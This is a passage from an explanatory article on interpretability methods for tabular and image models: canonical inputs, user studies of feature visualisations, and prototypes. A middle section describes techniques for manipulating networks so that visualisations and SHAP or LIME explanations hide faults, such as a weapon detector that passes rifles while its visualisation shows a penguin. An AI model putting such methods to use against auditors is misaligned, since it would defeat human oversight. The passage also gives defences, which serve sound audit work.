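The first test is whether the canonical input obeys the table's rules, because a program can check this exactly. Distance is harder to judge, since typical distances grow with the number of columns. One solution is to measure the distance from each held-out applicant to the nearest training row, then compare the canonical input's own distance with these, using the same scaling throughout. A distance of zero is also a warning, because the canonical input then duplicates a training applicant's record.

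### Predicting scores on held-out rows

A hypothesis has to be specific enough for a test to show it is wrong. The loan network's canonical input has 31 years of employment, which suggests that long employment raises the score. In the failed case, it does so only for applicants with incomes above 100,000, who make up 6% of the held-out set. The search had already reached an income in that range, so the score's gradient with respect to years of employment was positive.

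The wording of the hypothesis matters too. The bank's repayment classifier, z = 5.6x₁ − 4.4x₂, subtracts local prices from income, and its canonical input combines a high income with low prices. Consider two predictions an analyst might make from that row:

- Of two applicants with the same income, the one in the cheaper town gets the higher score. This is always right.
- Of any two applicants, the one in the cheaper town gets the higher score. This is right only half the time, because the score is unrelated to the price level among the bank's actual applicants.

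The recoloured goldfish photographs of Kıral and colleagues were a test of this kind, and a stronger one than agreement with a saliency map.

### Whether synthetic images help people predict a network

Researchers have measured how well people make such predictions after seeing optimised images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied feature maps, which are groups of hidden units that apply the same filter across an image. Participants saw examples that activated a feature map strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

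Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% of the time with real photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% for synthetic images and 91% for real ones, and experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating example, accuracy fell to about 64% for synthetic images and 73% for real ones.

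The comparison may favour real examples, because the two photographs participants chose between were also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly need explanations of how networks respond to natural inputs. That reply also applies to bank staff who want to understand decisions on actual applicants, but it is less relevant to someone searching for failures outside the data.

Synthetic images should have an advantage over photographs when features occur together. A photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the face, so it can't show which of the two a unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They showed 323 crowd workers two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and the workers chose the copy they expected to activate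 the unit more.

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Real photographs, alone or with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63% without any examples. The synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than real ones, and combining the two didn't help further.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest of these studies. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine image networks, and 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks. Real examples were more helpful than synthetic ones in every network where they tested both. For two networks, they then made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from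 the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy with synthetic examples fell almost to chance, and accuracy with real examples also dropped sharply.

This last result is a reason for caution with tabular classifiers, because a canonical input is also an extreme example. Knowing the loan network's highest-scoring row may do little to help someone predict which of two applicants near the approval threshold scores higher.

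### Clearer images in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods produce images that people find easier to recognise. *VITAL* adjusts an image until the network's internal activations are distributed similarly to those of real images. In its main study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a word or a set of photographs, and described other images in their own words. They gave *VITAL*'s images higher ratings, and their descriptions were closer to the correct class names.

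Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, guide a diffusion model towards samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, s(x) the activation of the chosen feature and β the strength of the guidance. With β = 1, an activation 2 units higher multiplies an image's weight by 7.4. Four people rated the clarity of images for 100 features on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for this method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that guides a generator through text prompts.

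Neither result shows whether the new images help people predict a network's behaviour. An image can be clear because the method pulled it towards real photographs. The clarity ratings also did not include real examples for comparison. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

They also point out that if an analyst keeps every real example above a high cutoff, many will lie only just above it, so moving the cutoff slightly can change much of the selection. A bank that shows its top 1% of applicants could check this by repeating the selection with the top 0.5% and 2%.

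### Networks altered to give misleading results

A developer can also build a network whose canonical inputs have nothing to do with its behaviour on real data. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, do this with a small circuit. Let F be the unit's original activation, D the activation of an unrelated unit, and E a detector that gives 1 for real inputs and 0 for inputs from a search. For a large constant k, the altered unit computes

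A = max(0, F − k(1 − E)) + max(0, D − kE).

For a real input, E = 1, so the second term is zero and A equals F. During a search, E = 0, so A equals D and the search maximises D instead of F. In a loan network, F could be a score that penalises one group of applicants and D a harmless-looking score. The detector could easily distinguish the search from real inputs if the search passed through rows with fractional counts or mixed categories.

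Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the last layer of an image network, so that visualising each class produced another class's visualisation. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method adds units that stay at zero for all the training data and switch on only at the much higher activations that a search reaches. It gave all 512 units in one layer nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

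An auditor could discover these extra parts by inspecting the network's architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, presented in 2025, avoid this by changing only the weights. They retrain the network so that, between the usual starting points and a chosen target t, the gradient is approximately γ(t − x). Each step of size α then gives

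x_new = (1 − αγ)x + αγt.

If αγ = 0.1, 50 steps reduce a search's distance from the target to about 0.5% of its starting value, wherever in that region the search began. A second term in the training loss keeps the network's activations on real data close to their original values.

In one demonstration, researchers used a network with two numeric inputs, in effect a two-column table. In a larger one, they trained a weapon detector to classify assault rifles as harmless, then hid the fault. The visualisation of the detector's assault-rifle feature changed to a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly. The detector recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before the change.

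They defend against this by looking at the real images that activate the feature most. About 91 of the top 100 were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed that kind of penguin. For a tabular model, an auditor could do the same with held-out applicants, and could also start searches from real rows scattered across the data. Always starting from the average row makes the manipulation easier, because the manipulator needs to know where searches usually begin.

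Other explanations can be manipulated in similar ways. *Don't trust your eyes* notes that researchers have also manipulated selections of real examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how a model can discriminate on real data yet receive harmless-looking explanations from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model around one row. Predictions tested on held-out rows are harder to fake, because the developer would have to change how the model treats those rows.

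### Ordinary networks and the limits of a maximum

Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered image network, since most developers have no reason to deceive anyone. For each layer, they compared the activations caused by a class's visualisation with those caused by real images of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two real images from the same class typically scored 1 and two from different classes typically scored 0. Similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

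The analyst could run the same check on a loan network by comparing the canonical input's hidden activations with those of real approved applicants. If the network has only a few hidden units, a correlation would be too crude, and listing the active units would be simpler. If the canonical input fails the check, it is a poor guide to how the network processes ordinary applicants, but passing doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right.

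The same paper proves that a function's highest and lowest points, and its values there, are generally not enough to predict its other values. This is true even of linear functions with more than one input. For example, take two loan models with columns between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

Two models can both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so that their canonical inputs are identical, but still differ elsewhere. At (1, 0), for example, the first model gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The theorem applies to tabular data as directly as to images.

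An analyst who knows that the models are linear can distinguish them with only one input gradient, or with a search that uses a squared penalty instead of limits. No such shortcut exists for a general neural network, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

### The case for prototypes in tables

Since real examples did so well with images, they may also deserve a larger role in explaining tabular models. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue for this in their position paper, *Overlooked and Underutilized*. Their "prototypes" include whole real rows that represent a class and "prototypical parts", which are combinations of a few columns with limits on their values. One example is a property of at least 250 square metres, within 2 kilometres of the city centre and built in 2020 or later. A reader can recognise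 this as a luxury property without weighing each column separately.

One reason to prefer parts of rows to whole rows is that whole rows become hard to read as tables grow. People can take in an image at a glance, but they have to read a 500-column row one value at a time, and working memory holds only about seven items. This problem applies equally to real rows and canonical inputs. An analyst can shorten a canonical input by showing only the columns that shifted consistently over many searches, but this omits the values that would reveal an implausible combination.

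Plausibility is another concern. A basic counterfactual search can produce an implausible record, such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate, whereas a prototype lies where real data are common. But even a real row can mislead by including columns that the model ignores.

Publishing real rows as prototypes also threatens privacy. Someone could link a patient's or borrower's record to other data, or learn that the person was in the training set. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore call for synthetic prototypes that stay faithful to the data and satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what is published. Ordinary canonical inputs do not satisfy it, because neither the classifier's training nor the search limits the influence of a single record. A generator trained on the same records could also reproduce one of them.

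The proposal is hard to put into practice because few neural networks can learn prototypical parts from tables, and no standard tabular data sets have known parts to check the results against. The two researchers suggest planting such parts in synthetic tables. An analyst could also use these tables to test canonical inputs, knowing which combinations of columns a good model should use.

### What user studies leave open for tables

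Some of the evidence for using prototypes with tabular data comes from other kinds of data. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a user study in which people preferred examples to feature attribution, but it covered images, text and audio. They describe human evaluation as rare and say that the claimed cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in demanding real-world settings.

Hase and Bansal (2020) tested explanations of text and tabular models with people, but in 2020 Borowski and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested activation maximisation with people. Their experiments and the later ones described here used images, so the accuracy figures should not be applied to tables. The advantage of real examples could well be smaller for tables, because an optimised image often looks strange beside a photograph, while a canonical row has the same format and column names as a real one.

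Until there is direct evidence, the choice between real rows and canonical inputs depends on the question. Real rows are the safer starting point for showing staff which applicants the model favours, if privacy rules allow it. Canonical inputs are more useful for learning which columns drive the score, or how the model behaves where the bank has no data.

The image experiments suggest a way to compare the two directly. One group of bank staff could see canonical inputs, another high-scoring real applicants, and a third no examples. Everyone would then choose which of two held-out applicants gets the higher score. The third group is needed because staff already expect a higher income to help. For the same reason, the applicant with the lower income should get the higher score in some pairs. The repayment classifier, for instance, gives an applicant with an income of 1 and a price level of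 −1 a logit gap of 10, but gives one with an income of 1.5 and a price level of 1 a gap of only 4.
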